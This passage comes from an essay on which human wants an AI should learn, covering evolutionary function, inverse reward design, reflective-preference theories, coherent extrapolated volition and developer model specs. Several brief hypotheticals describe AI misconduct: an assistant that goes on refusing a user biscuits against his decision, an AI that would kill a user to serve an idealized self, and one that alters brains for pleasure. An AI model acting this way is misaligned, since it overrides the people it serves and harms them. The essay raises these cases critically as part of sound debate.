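Millum objects that Foot has no good way to find out what a trait's function is, whereas biologists can test claims about adaptation. For instance, many male crickets and katydids give their mates a packet of food, which might serve to feed the young or to prolong mating. Darryl Gwynne compared related species and ran experiments, and found that in most crickets it serves to prolong mating. Millum therefore thinks Foot should adopt the evolutionary concept of function, but he sees that this would undermine her ethics, since selection is unlikely to have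 made people as virtuous as possible.

### Working back from a reward to a goal

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) presents a formal method for recovering the purpose behind an AI system's imperfect reward. The method treats the reward a designer writes down as evidence of what the designer wanted, and interprets that reward in light of the environment the designer had in mind.

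In the main example in "Inverse Reward Design", Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward on maps of dirt and grass, but the robot later meets lava, which she never considered. A robot that takes her reward literally may drive straight into it. A robot that uses inverse reward design works out that any score for lava would have led to the same behaviour on Alice's maps, so the score she happened to give it is no evidence of what she wanted the robot to do about lava. It considers a range of goals that fit her reward and plans for the worst of them, so it goes around the lava. In simulations, this robot entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally.

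Let R be the reward that the designer chose and G a possible true goal. V(R, G) is how well the behaviour that R produces in the training environment scores by the standard of G, on average. The method assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that work well where they expect to use them:

P(R | G) = exp(β × V(R, G)) / Σ exp(β × V(R′, G)),

where the sum runs over every reward R′ that the designer could have chosen, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing. Bayes' rule then turns this around:

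P(G | R) ∝ P(R | G) × P(G).

P(G) is how plausible the goal was beforehand. Some goals give high scores to everything, so the sum ensures that a goal gains support only if R serves it better than the alternatives would have.

Evolution is a useful illustration of the method, though Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't apply it there. Natural selection takes the place of Alice, the ancestral world replaces her maps, and the taste for eating replaces her reward. Suppose there were four possible tastes: −0.6, 0, 1/3 and 1. The "designer's" goal was either reproductive success or as much eating as possible, and we initially consider the two equally likely. In Samuelson and Swinkels's old world, the four tastes score as follows.

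| Taste | Score if the goal is success | Score if the goal is eating |
|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 0.376 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.50 |
| 1/3 | 0.525 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 1.00 |

With β set at 20, a designer who wanted success would choose a taste of 1/3 with probability 0.44. A designer who wanted eating would choose it with probability about 0.012, because a taste of 1 makes the agent eat every time. A taste of 1/3 is therefore about 38 times as likely if the designer wanted success. On this reasoning, people's moderate liking for food is evidence that it evolved to achieve something other than eating itself.

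The method returns fitness because selection favoured fitness. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take the problem of designing a reward from Singh and colleagues, and they equate a designer's "true utility function" with the fitness function in that earlier work. But the method can't distinguish between goals that would have favoured the same tastes in the ancestral world. If having healthy children and having many descendants went together there, inherited wants don't show which of them matters now that, with contraception, people can have healthy children without having many descendants. Contraception is like the lava in this way, and an AI that planned for the worst case might steer people away from it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that such caution also makes a robot avoid good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold.

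The illustration also raises the question of whose goal should count. According to *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a later paper on the method, the designer knows the true reward implicitly. Alice knows what she wanted and the robot could ask her, but natural selection wanted nothing and can't answer questions. People are in the robot's position here, not Alice's, so an AI that recovered fitness this way would serve the process that produced its users instead of the users themselves.

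The same method can treat the user as the designer. Suppose the man's shop sold only fruit and crackers when he told his assistant to buy whatever snack was cheapest. The shop now sells doughnuts. His instruction is weak evidence that he wants them, so a sensible assistant would check with him before buying them, and it would then be working toward his own aims.

### Who would accept the trade

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, tests whether people care about fitness by asking what they would give up for it. He considers an offer to kill you and use your atoms to build something that spreads your genes as effectively as those atoms allow. If fitness were your goal, this would be about the best offer anyone could make you, but hardly anyone would take it. Soares also doubts that parents would think they had lost almost everything of value if their children moved into silicon and no longer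 had genomes.

Another of Soares's cases counts against serving each function separately. Someone offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a module that serves the same function, such as getting you to settle in safe places with plenty of food, but with more foresight. If you worry that losing your love of art would make you less attractive to partners, the offer includes an adjustment that exactly makes up for this. The module would serve the function better than your enjoyment does, but Soares would still refuse, and most people probably would too, because they want to enjoy the view.

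A defender could reply that refusing something doesn't show that it is bad for you. The teenager with anorexia refuses food, and we don't conclude that she should starve. But we want her to eat for the sake of her health and because she would probably want to if she recovered, and those reasons would be just as good if she never planned to have children.

People are more open to changing some of their wants to suit the modern world. The man with the biscuits might welcome a drug that dulled his taste for sugar, but few parents would take one that dulled their love for their children, even if that love now lowered their fitness. Both drugs could bring people closer to the wants that selection would favour today, so people must be using some other standard to choose between them.

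### Which function an AI should serve

Even an AI that accepted this target would often not know what a want evolved to achieve. Millum notes that stags' antlers may have evolved for defence against predators, for fights between males, or for both. Some traits are side effects of other adaptations and have no function. The function of a few genes is to get into more than their share of eggs or sperm, which benefits the gene at the expense of the animal that carries it.

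Experiments like Gwynne's can settle some of these questions. But even with a complete evolutionary history of hunger, a designer wouldn't know whether to help people get calories, survive or leave descendants.

### From what evolved to what an AI should do

David Hume argued that facts alone don't establish what ought to be. Dearnaley tries to avoid this problem by making only factual claims. When he writes that people "should" do something, he usually means that humans, for evolutionary reasons, tend to judge that they should. This is a reasonable way to study human values, but it doesn't establish that a designer should build an AI that serves them.

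Dearnaley relies on engineering for that step. People make tools for their own benefit, as beavers build dams for theirs, and a good tool does its job well. A defender can correctly add that every target, including expressed preferences, needs a premise about what AI ought to do, but some of these premises are more attractive than others. Many people accept that what someone wants gives others some reason to help them get it. It is much harder to see why the effect that once caused a want to spread should give anyone a reason to act, unless somebody still cares about that effect. The appeal to engineering also lends some support to expressed preferences, since engineers normally ask their customers what they want a tool to do.

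### Ugly functions

Selection favoured whatever spread genes, which may have included favouritism, aggression and the pursuit of dominance. One of Dearnaley's readers objected that taking values from evolutionary psychology would probably lead to tribalism. Dearnaley agrees that it would have done so on the savannah. But in a connected world of eight billion people, some of them in nuclear-armed alliances, he thinks people should treat the whole species and its pets as their tribe. He calls the old tendency to think in small groups maladaptive.

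A nuclear war could end everyone's line of descent, which gives humanity a good reason to give up tribalism. The reason is weaker for any one person, who may gain from favouring insiders while others keep the peace. Dearnaley can also appeal to the evolved sense of fairness, but he has to explain why fairness should prevail over the equally evolved preference for one's own group.

Foot's approach faces a similar problem. Scott Woodcock argues that it either endorses some morally objectionable traits as natural for humans or relies on a standard that doesn't come from nature. Jessy Jordan defends Foot by accepting that her standard goes beyond what is typical of the species but denying that this is a fatal weakness. That defense may work for Foot's ethics, but it offers little help to a designer who hoped to derive the standard from human biology.

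### Biscuits, a school place and a flat

Advice based on evolved functions is most sensible for the sweet tooth, because many people already want to follow it. An assistant that aimed to keep the man well nourished would buy him fewer biscuits, and evolutionary theory would help it predict when he will crave them. If he instead decides to keep eating biscuits and accept the consequences, his wants no longer match the evolved function. Dearnaley would probably leave him alone while the stakes were low, but an assistant that served re-adapted wants would go on refusing him biscuits for the sake of tastes he doesn't have.

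An AI that maximized fitness would give strange advice to parents who want a good school for their daughter. In the Swedish records, people with smaller families had more prosperous descendants but fewer of them, so the AI might tell the parents to spend the money on another baby. If their daughter were adopted, her success would count only to the extent that it helped their blood relatives. Dearnaley's definition leads to a more recognisable answer because it includes both the parents' love and their sense of fairness toward other people's children, but it doesn't include a way to weigh the two when only one school place is left.

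In the landlord's case, the result depends on why suspicion of outsiders evolved. If it evolved as a defence against disease, an assistant could protect him with vaccines and good ventilation, and would have no reason to reject foreign applicants. That would be better than copying his past decisions. But if the suspicion evolved because it helped groups keep land and food for themselves, serving its function would mean keeping the applicants out. Researchers may never find out which explanation is right, and the applicants should be treated fairly whether or not they do.

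## The case for learning what people would want on reflection

Dearnaley's proposal and the repairs to expressed preferences both ended up appealing to what people would want on reflection. A value learner can aim at this from the start, and correct people by their own standard. The man with the biscuits has to accept only what he himself would want if he thought about it properly, not a dietician's idea of a good life.

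Philosophers have defined "properly" in several ways, and the differences matter for what an AI would do.

### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed a test for rational desires that a patient person could almost carry out. Whenever a desire arises, the person repeatedly calls to mind, as vividly as possible, the relevant facts that the science and evidence of the day can supply. Nobody may praise, scold or reward the person during the process, because only the information should have an effect. Brandt called this cognitive psychotherapy. A desire is rational if it would survive the process or result from it, and irrational if it would disappear. The test concerns what the actual person would want for himself or herself after the process.

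Learning what people would want on reflection is well suited to desires they have picked up by accident. A woman of forty may still fear every dog she meets because a terrier bit her when she was four. Her fear rests on an association, and repeated vivid reminders that most dogs are harmless can weaken it.

A taste for sugar is different. Newborn babies like sweetness, so the taste isn't learned from a misleading experience, and it doesn't depend on believing that sugar is healthy. If the man pictures a dentist's drill every time he wants a biscuit, he may lose learned habits such as having one with his evening tea. But the next biscuit will taste as good as the last, and the pleasure will renew the desire. (Food poisoning can put someone off a food for years, but through nausea rather than information.) Brandt accepted that a desire that won't go away counts as rational.

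The man might still give up biscuits, because his wish to be healthy would also survive the therapy, and he might give it more weight with the facts vividly in mind. But Brandt's test gives him no reason to call the sweet tooth itself a mistake. That seems right for Jane, who is happy to like cake, but less so for someone who wishes he didn't have the craving.

Imagining something vividly can also make people's desires worse. The philosopher Allan Gibbard objected that an honest official who dwelt on everything bribes could buy might come to want bribes. By Brandt's definition, the new desire would be rational.

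### Lewis's desire to desire

In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), David Lewis distinguished desiring something from valuing it. To value something, he argued, is to desire to desire it. His examples include a thoughtful addict who wants his drug-induced daze but hates himself for wanting it. On his theory, something is a value if we would desire to desire it after imagining as fully as possible what it would be like.

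To apply this to the sweet tooth, the man would imagine a life with it and a life without it, including walking past the bakery and feeling nothing much. He might then want not to have the craving, even if it was as strong as ever. A desire can therefore fail Lewis's test but survive Brandt's. How firmly a desire is built in affects whether it would disappear, but not whether the person would want to have it, so an inborn desire can fail Lewis's test as easily as a learned one. But someone who fully imagined a birthday on which the cake gave no pleasure might be glad to have a sweet tooth.

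Lewis's theory concerns what "we" want for ourselves, where "we" means the speaker and others with the same dispositions. He left open how many people that includes. To apply the test to one user's preferences, a designer would have to narrow "we" to that user.

### Railton and Smith on the ideal adviser

Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and homesick and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated or that milk would be hard for him to digest. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who has full and vivid knowledge of Lonnie's body and situation and makes no errors in reasoning. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear liquids. In Railton's account, a person's good is what such an informed version of them would want them to want, if that version were about to take their place.

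There are therefore two selves, the man with the biscuits and the fully informed version of him who acts as adviser, and only the adviser's wishes for the actual man count. The adviser would have no use for a book about diet, but he might want the man to read one. He would also know the man's weaknesses. If a complete ban would end with the man eating a whole packet in the car park, the adviser might prefer that he keep a few biscuits in the house.

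Michael Smith makes the same distinction with an example adapted from Gary Watson. A squash player has just lost and is so angry that he wants to hit his opponent with the racket. A fully rational player would walk over and shake hands. But the actual player would probably lose control if he got that close, so his fully rational self would want him to leave the court.

Smith's account, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), requires more of the ideal self than Railton's. A fully rational agent has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and has made their desires fit together. The agent can do this by adopting a general desire because it explains several particular ones, or by dropping a desire that nothing else supports. A craving for biscuits would lose influence if it conflicted with most of what the man cares about. Smith also expected all fully rational agents to agree about what to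 do in the same circumstances, which many philosophers doubt.

### Harsanyi's true preferences

The economist John Harsanyi wanted preferences that he could add up. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), he distinguished the manifest preferences that people show in their behaviour from their true preferences, which are those they would have with all the relevant facts, the most careful reasoning and a state of mind suited to rational choice. A society should then maximize the average of everyone's utility:

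W = (U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ) / n,

where each U measures how well an outcome satisfies one person's true preferences. Each person's better-informed self therefore does the wanting for that person, and the sum does the choosing for everybody.

Harsanyi left antisocial preferences out of the sum of utilities, including those from sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He thought utilitarian morality rests on goodwill toward others, and that goodwill gives no one a reason to help someone act on ill will.

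Suppose the landlord's flat is worth 10 points to a foreign applicant and 6 to a local one. The landlord and eight neighbours would each lose 1 point if a foreigner moved in, simply because they dislike foreigners. Letting the flat to the foreign applicant then gives a total of 10 − 9 = 1, which is less than 6, so the local applicant gets it. If we leave out the dislike, the foreign applicant wins by 10 to 6.

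The exclusion works only if the neighbours feel ill will, and someone who would just like to chat with the people next door in their own language feels none. Harsanyi went further in a 1988 essay and excluded all preferences about how other people's lives go. This rule would settle the case of the flat, but it would also exclude the parents' wish for their daughter to do well, leaving only what she wants for herself.

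### The three test cases under each account

The table applies the five accounts to the test cases. Some of the philosophers never discussed such cases, so the answers are what their definitions seem to imply.

| Account | Who wants, and for whom | Sweet tooth | Love of one's child | Suspicion of outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brandt | The person after repeated vivid reminders, for himself or herself | Probably survives, as does the wish for health | Survives | Loses whatever rests on false beliefs; the rest may survive |
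| Lewis | We, after imagining the thing fully, for ourselves | Fails if the person would rather not have it | Passes easily | Depends on whether the person would want to feel it |
| Railton | A fully informed adviser, for the actual person | The adviser wants the man to eat less sugar, by whatever means will work for him | The adviser wants the parents to keep it | The adviser considers what it costs the landlord |
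| Smith | A fully rational self, for the actual self | Loses influence if it conflicts with other desires | Fits with much else that parents want | Has to fit the landlord's other views about judging people |
| Harsanyi | Everyone's better-informed self, each for himself or herself | Counts for as much as careful thought would give it | Counts, alongside the wishes of other families (in the 1977 version) | Counts for nothing where it is ill will |

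All five accounts would help with a landlord who has his facts wrong. If he refuses foreigners because he thinks they don't pay, learning that they pay as reliably as anyone would remove his reason. But he might still defend his suspicion as loyalty after he had learned everything, and idealizing him further might not change his mind. The applicants would then need protection from another source. Harsanyi includes their preferences in his sum. Railton adds a separate account of morality, in which everyone's interests count equally. A designer who borrowed only Railton's account of a person's good would leave this protection out.

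### Coherent extrapolated volition, clause by clause

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) asked what a superintelligent machine should do for all of humanity at once. He proposed that it should first work out what people would want if they were improved in certain ways, and he explained many of these improvements using the example of a man called Fred.

Three of the clauses concern changes to a single person. Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so if he "knew more" he would ask for that box. Someone planning to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a simpler way if he thought for another week, and he would prefer that way if he "thought faster". The third clause is "were more the people we wished we were". Fred has decided to murder Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but his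 real motive is hatred. He believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who doesn't hate. If he hated less, his plan would horrify him, so his volition doesn't include the murder.

The next clauses make the proposal collective. People influence one another's values, so the AI should work out what they would want if they "had grown up farther together", instead of modelling each person alone. It should rely on the extrapolation where it "converges rather than diverges", and leave options open where the future depends on decisions that humanity hasn't made. It should act where people's wishes "cohere rather than interfere". A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%, so Yudkowsky's proposal is not a majority vote.

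The last two clauses apply the process to itself. The AI should extrapolate wishes "as we wish that extrapolated", so Fred can have a say in which of his desires the AI includes. It should also interpret them "as we wish that interpreted", which allows the process to rewrite or replace itself. If people would not want such a machine at all, it should shut down.

The individual accounts cover only what one person would want. Harsanyi's average includes everyone and always ranks the options, whereas Yudkowsky's AI would do nothing where people's wishes don't cohere. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later explanation of the proposal, gives the example that nearly everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips, but people might never agree on pizza toppings. The AI should prevent people from being turned into paperclips and leave pizza toppings alone. Presumably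 it would also leave the man's biscuits alone, and protect parents' love for their children because so many people share it. It could not give every family the same school place, because their wishes conflict. It might protect the landlord's applicants if they cared much more about having a home than other people cared about keeping them out.

The argument for the proposal rests largely on humility. If the ancient Greeks had built a superintelligence and given it their own values, they might have told it to promote glorious deaths in battle. Yudkowsky thinks people today could be just as wrong about something, and he sees no reason programmers should get more votes than anyone else. Arbital adds that people who disagree about values may still agree on a procedure. Two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron can agree on an experiment to measure it, especially before they know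 the result.

The choice of procedure can be dangerous, however. In a note added to the page in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with finding a flaw in one way of combining people's wishes. In this scheme, everyone bargains over the future, and if they fail to agree, a random draw makes one person dictator. Suppose 99% of people would create a heaven worth 1 to everyone else, and 1% would create a hell worth −100. If bargaining fails, an ordinary person can expect

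0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01.

This is worse than nothing, so the 99% would gain by giving the 1% the entire future in return for a promise not to create the hell. Harsanyi would have left the wish for a hell out of the calculation. A designer who would otherwise count every idealized wish needs to exclude similar wishes or start the bargaining from a safer point.

### What Yudkowsky thinks of the proposal now

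Yudkowsky wrote that the essay setting out his proposal was "already obsolete" because he had confused a procedure for finding out what humanity wants with a description of a nice place to live. He now thought that his rules about how much agreement the AI needs before acting belonged mainly to the description. *Grounding value learning in evolutionary psychology* overstates this when it repeats a claim that he considered the proposal itself obsolete almost as soon as he had published it.

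Yudkowsky kept the main idea. His later essay *What I Think, If Not Why* refers readers to the 2004 paper for the argument that programmers should not give an AI a set of values they happen to like, which he describes as the first, middle and last thing he says about friendly AI. According to Arbital, coherent extrapolated volition is the ideal goal for an extremely advanced AI if its makers are extremely confident that they can align it, but the first such AI should have a much more limited task. In his 2023 note, Yudkowsky doubts that humans of ordinary intelligence should try to implement the proposal at all, even after long deliberation. He still treats it as an ideal, but not as a plan for the systems companies are building.

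### Reflection in developers' documents

AI companies have adopted a more modest version of the idea. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values that Anthropic wants its AI model Claude to have. Anthropic uses the document in training and acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to it.

Askell and colleagues say that people may rely on Claude in ways they "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, and Claude can simply provide it, but the case is different if the person has said they want to become a better programmer. Claude can also give emotional support to someone who relies on it, while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. Askell and colleagues want people to return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because it adds something to their lives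 and not because they feel compelled to.

This standard is close to Lewis's, since it depends on whether people would want to have the pull they feel. But the constitution also limits how far Claude may go in correcting people. Claude should not assume too much about what a user "really" wants, and it should ask when a request is ambiguous. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can object but should then try to fix it that way. Askell and colleagues also rely on common wisdom about what makes someone good company, such as that flattery is corrosive and moralizing is disrespectful. This standard of shared norms could conflict with the reflective one if a user still wanted flattery after thinking it over.

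OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) starts closer to expressed preferences. In the 27 October 2025 version, the company describes its assistant as a tool for empowering users and aims to maximize their autonomy as far as is safe and feasible. Fixed rules prohibit some kinds of serious harm, but users can change many of the defaults, some of them without asking explicitly. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing.

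OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that truthfulness and objectivity are harder to switch off because users have to ask for the change explicitly. OpenAI wants to keep these defaults from drifting with the mood of a conversation. The requirement also prompts a little reflection, since users at least have to put into words what they want. OpenAI also commits to optimizing answers for users' benefit, rather than for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Judging whether an hour on the site was beneficial requires a standard other than its length. One possible standard is whether the user would endorse the hour on reflection, and another is the user's welfare.

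OpenAI does not want its models to pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative. It says that if it trained them to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, it would be ruling on moral questions very broadly. This resembles Sugden's worry about people who correct other people's choices. OpenAI is more willing to make allowances for users' age. Its *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced extra principles for users aged 13 to 17, on the ground that teenagers have different developmental needs from adults.

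Kazeev and Phan argue that AI should follow people's aspirations instead of the preferences their choices reveal. They present their minimum standards of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness as what people want when they reflect on the AI they would like to meet. The survey of 75 countries supports this mainly for truthfulness, and its short answers can't show what people would want after long reflection.

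Kazeev and Phan do not go as far as Yudkowsky's proposal, for two reasons. First, developers can already check a model's accuracy against the world, but nobody can yet check a claim about what humanity would want. Second, if idealized people approved of some kindly lies, an AI that followed their wishes would deceive its users. Kazeev and Phan would forbid those lies anyway, because in their view reflection helps to justify the standards but cannot overrule them.

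### Why idealize at all?

Idealizing someone's judgment usually makes sense when there is an independent fact to get right. To find out whether a soup is salty, you ask someone who doesn't have a cold, because the salt is there whatever anyone tastes and a healthy palate detects it better. David Enoch argues in *Why Idealize?* (2005) that philosophers who ground value in people's attitudes can't use this explanation, because in their view there is no independent value for a better-informed attitude to detect. If wanting something is what makes it good, it is unclear why a person's present wants aren't enough. Enoch suspects that these philosophers idealize only to avoid embarrassing answers.

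The challenge also applies to a designer who builds an assistant to serve the man's preferences because he has authority over his own life. If the assistant overrules him in favour of what a hypothetical, better-informed version of him would want, the designer needs to explain where that version's authority comes from.

David Sobel replied in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) that people need accurate information about an option before their attitude can count as an attitude to that option. In an example from Bernard Williams, a man wants a gin and tonic and thinks the bottle in front of him contains gin, but it contains petrol. Someone who hands him petrol and tonic has not given him what he wants. Fred's request for the wrong box is the same kind of mistake.

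This is a good reply, but it justifies only some of the improvements. It explains why Lonnie should know what milk would do to him, but not why anyone's desires should form a coherent set, as Smith requires, or why an AI should serve the person Fred wishes he were.

Connie Rosati's *Internalism and the Good for a Person* (1996) suggests a way to justify the others. She argues that an idealization has authority over someone only if that person would care about its results when thinking under ordinary good conditions, such as being awake, calm and sober. The man could use this test to accept or reject a proposed adviser. Yudkowsky's clause about extrapolating people's wishes in the way they would wish has a similar purpose. But someone who doesn't care, when calm and sober, what a better-informed self would think may not be open to correction at all.

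Yudkowsky also addressed readers who would rather have an AI follow a particular morality. He answered that the AI would extrapolate people's moral arguments too, so if an argument would persuade anyone with an open mind, it would also persuade the extrapolated people. But this reply assumes that the right morality is one that humans could be brought to accept.

A designer can avoid Enoch's challenge by holding that some things are good whatever anyone wants, and that reflection helps people notice them. The comparison with the soup then works, but reflective preferences would only be evidence of what is good, and the designer would have to abandon them wherever better evidence contradicted them.

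### When the ideal self is a stranger

An idealization can have a good rationale and still produce someone the actual person wouldn't recognise. Yudkowsky wonders whether Fred, a hunter-gatherer from islands where nobody has heard of AI, would recognise any future Fred who had learned enough to write a friendly AI and had rejected many of the islanders' beliefs. Sobel suggested in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that a self who knew at first hand what the best lives were like might view the actual person's life as most of us view life after severe brain damage, and might prefer to be dead. An AI that served this preference would kill its user.

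Railton's adviser model answers part of this worry. The adviser may love opera, but he won't recommend it to someone who can't stand it, because he has to consider what he would want if he were about to live that person's life, with that person's tastes and abilities. Railton also thought that a conception of someone's good would be intolerably alienated if it couldn't attract them even when they were rational and aware. But the adviser still judges with his own mind. Being about to take the person's place gives him a stake in the outcome, but he might still think that life not worth living. Rosati's condition offers more protection, since most people under ordinary good conditions would reject an adviser who wanted them dead.

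Yudkowsky measures the distance between a person and their extrapolated wish by how hard it would be to explain the wish to them. The distance is short if the person would readily agree, medium if they would agree only after a long education, and long if they would never understand the wish. Under his original rules, the AI would heed distant selves' objections more readily than their recommendations. For example, if our distant future selves valued cheesecake enormously for reasons we couldn't follow, the AI should perhaps stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but it should not fill everyone's life with them.

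When people help other people, Yudkowsky recommends staying within the short distance. Our predictions about what others would want are unreliable, and he thinks we have a strong evolved tendency to interfere in their lives for their own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept his decision. Yudkowsky doesn't extend this rule to a genie granting a dangerous wish. He thinks warning Fred and then granting the wish would be hardly better than murder. A grocery assistant has far less power than a genie, so it could tell Jane why it thinks she would choose fruit on reflection, and order the cream cake if she still disagreed.

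## The case for aiming at welfare or shared norms instead of preferences

Some philosophers and AI researchers think a machine should treat people's preferences only as evidence about something else. For example, it would use what the man with the biscuits wants, now or on reflection, to learn how well his life is going or how a good assistant ought to treat him.

### Preferences as evidence of welfare

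The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare* (2012) that getting what you want isn't what makes your life go well, even if your wants are informed and rational. *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* (2009), which he wrote with Michael McPherson, gives two reasons for separating welfare from preference: people often want things for the sake of others, and false beliefs can lead them to prefer what is worse for them. But Hausman and McPherson think economists can use preferences as evidence of welfare without first settling what welfare is.

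Hersch argues in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?* that the evidence preferences provide about well-being depends on three conditions. People must have true beliefs about their options, judge competently what is good for them, and choose with their own good in mind. A woman who doesn't know that her drink contains arsenic lacks true beliefs, and someone in an emotional crisis may judge badly whether dying would be good for her. A mildly hungry person who gives her sandwich to a starving stranger isn't aiming at her own good, so her choice isn't evidence that going hungry was good for her.

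Evolutionary mismatch can break any of these conditions. The people who called a flattering chatbot objective had a false belief about what they were getting. Someone who relies on feeling full to tell him when to stop will judge badly if he eats faster than his gut can signal. The man with the biscuits, however, knows what is in them and correctly judges that he should eat fewer. He is like Hersch's smoker, who knows that smoking is bad for her but continues from weakness of will. His preference fails the condition about aim, because the pull of sweetness isn't directed at his welfare. It wasn't directed at his ancestors' welfare either, but eating sweet things probably did them good more often than it does him.

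Samuelson and Swinkels's model shows how much a change in the world can weaken this kind of evidence. In the old world, 79% of the meals their agent accepts improve its chance of surviving to reproduce. In the new world, where it still has the old taste, only 26% do. Its refusals become more informative, since the share that are right rises from 75% to 100%. (These figures follow from the model's assumptions but do not appear in the paper, and they concern reproductive success, not welfare.) By the same reasoning, an assistant should learn little when the man puts biscuits in his basket, but a lot if he takes them out one week.

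Parents who spend their savings on their daughter's education also aren't aiming at their own good, but not because of any mismatch. Their choice isn't a mistake, even though it is poor evidence of what is good for them. An AI that used Hausman's conditions to find errors would therefore have to distinguish generosity from weakness of will.

A designer also needs a way to check whether the conditions hold. Hausman relies on platitudes, for example that enjoyment adds to well-being and illness reduces it. Hersch objects that platitudes support other measures of welfare just as well, and that these measures can conflict. In a study of colonoscopies, patients' later preferences barely correlated with how long the procedure lasted (0.03), but correlated much more strongly with the average of the worst pain and the pain in the last three minutes (0.67). Patients may therefore prefer a longer procedure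 with more total pain if it ends gently. Platitudes don't settle whether the shorter procedure or the better memory is better for them.

Hersch concludes that policy-makers must commit to a theory of well-being, choose a measure on practical grounds, or give up trying to promote well-being. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, also thinks Hausman and McPherson need a further argument to show that preferences are reliable evidence. The view that Hausman and McPherson reject still has supporters. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* maintains that welfare consists in satisfying informed preferences.

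### Pleasure, objective lists and capabilities

A designer who wants a theory of welfare that isn't based on preferences has three main options. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure rather than suffering. Objective-list theorists hold that things such as health, knowledge and friendship are good for people whether or not they want them. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum focus on capabilities, meaning what a person is really able to do and be. In Sen's example, someone who is fasting and someone who is starving both go without food, but only the person fasting could have eaten.

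A hedonist assistant would weigh the man's enjoyment of biscuits against the toothache and illness they might cause. This improves on learning from what people eat. The volunteers in the hospital trial overate ultra-processed food without enjoying it noticeably more, so an AI that aimed at pleasure would have had little reason to serve it. An assistant that used an objective list of goods would give weight to his health even if he didn't, but most lists also include enjoyment, so it would need a way to weigh the two. An assistant that aimed at capabilities would try to make sure he was able to stop eating biscuits, then leave the decision to him. Sugden's opportunity criterion also protects his options, but a shop full of fruit satisfies it even if he can't resist the biscuits.

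All three theories support parents' love for their daughter, because children who are loved tend to be happier, healthier and more capable. But when she applies for a school place, another child would benefit from it as much as she would, so no theory of welfare alone gives the parents' assistant a reason to favour her. The assistant would need a separate rule about how far people may put their own families first.

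The landlord's applicants do better under these theories than under most theories based on preference. Losing a home makes people miserable, damages their health and takes away many of their options, whereas the landlord loses only a little peace of mind. Harsanyi had to add a rule to exclude the neighbours' ill will. An objective list theory needs no such rule because it gives no value to getting your way about who lives next door, but hedonism does need one, because enough irritated neighbours could outweigh one homeless applicant.

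Selection shaped what people enjoy as well as what they choose, so pleasure is an awkward target for anyone trying to avoid evolved wants. For example, selection helps explain both why sugar tastes good and why people buy it. If feelings adjust to new circumstances, as Robson and Samuelson argue, an AI that tried to keep people in constant pleasure might succeed sooner by altering their brains than by improving their lives.

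Hedonists can answer that natural selection explains why burns hurt, but that a burn is bad for you however the pain evolved. That seems right about pain, but it doesn't tell a designer whether an AI should change what people evolved to enjoy. Hausman rejects preference satisfaction as a theory of welfare, but he argues in *Hedonism and Welfare Economics* (2010) that economists are still better off using it than trying to maximise happiness, partly because "happiness" is so ambiguous.

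### Four theses about preferences

An AI may not need a theory of the good life if it has good standards for its job. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues arrive at this proposal by rejecting four theses that they find throughout alignment research:

- People's behaviour comes close to maximising the satisfaction of their preferences.
- Rational agents, including well-designed AI systems, maximise expected utility.
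- An AI that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
- An AI that serves many people should do the same for their combined preferences.

One objection to the thesis about behaviour is that people depart from it systematically. Another is that preferences aren't basic, because people construct them from values and reasons, which a ranking of options leaves out. If a woman puts her career before her relationships, her choices look the same in the data whether she is ambitious or under pressure from her family.

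One argument against expected utility theory is that a rational person can find two options incomparable, such as two very different careers, while a utility function must rank one above the other or give them equal value. Another is that the theory places no limits on what people may want, so a landlord who consistently turned away foreigners would count as rational.

A person's preferences become hard to serve when they change. If they change because the person learned something, an AI can aim at the better-informed preference. But preferences also drift, adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings, or change when someone deliberately takes up a new way of life. In those cases, neither the earlier nor the later preference is necessarily better informed.

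The main argument for combining everyone's preferences is a theorem of Harsanyi's. Suppose that each person and the AI satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and that the AI prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. Given some technical assumptions, its utility for an outcome x must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x).

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that every person has such a utility function, or that anyone can compare one person's utility with another's. They add that no planner could compute the best outcome for all of humanity, and that no company or government capable of building an impartial planner has an incentive to do so. Trying to build one would also put immense power in a few hands.

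### Standards for an assistant

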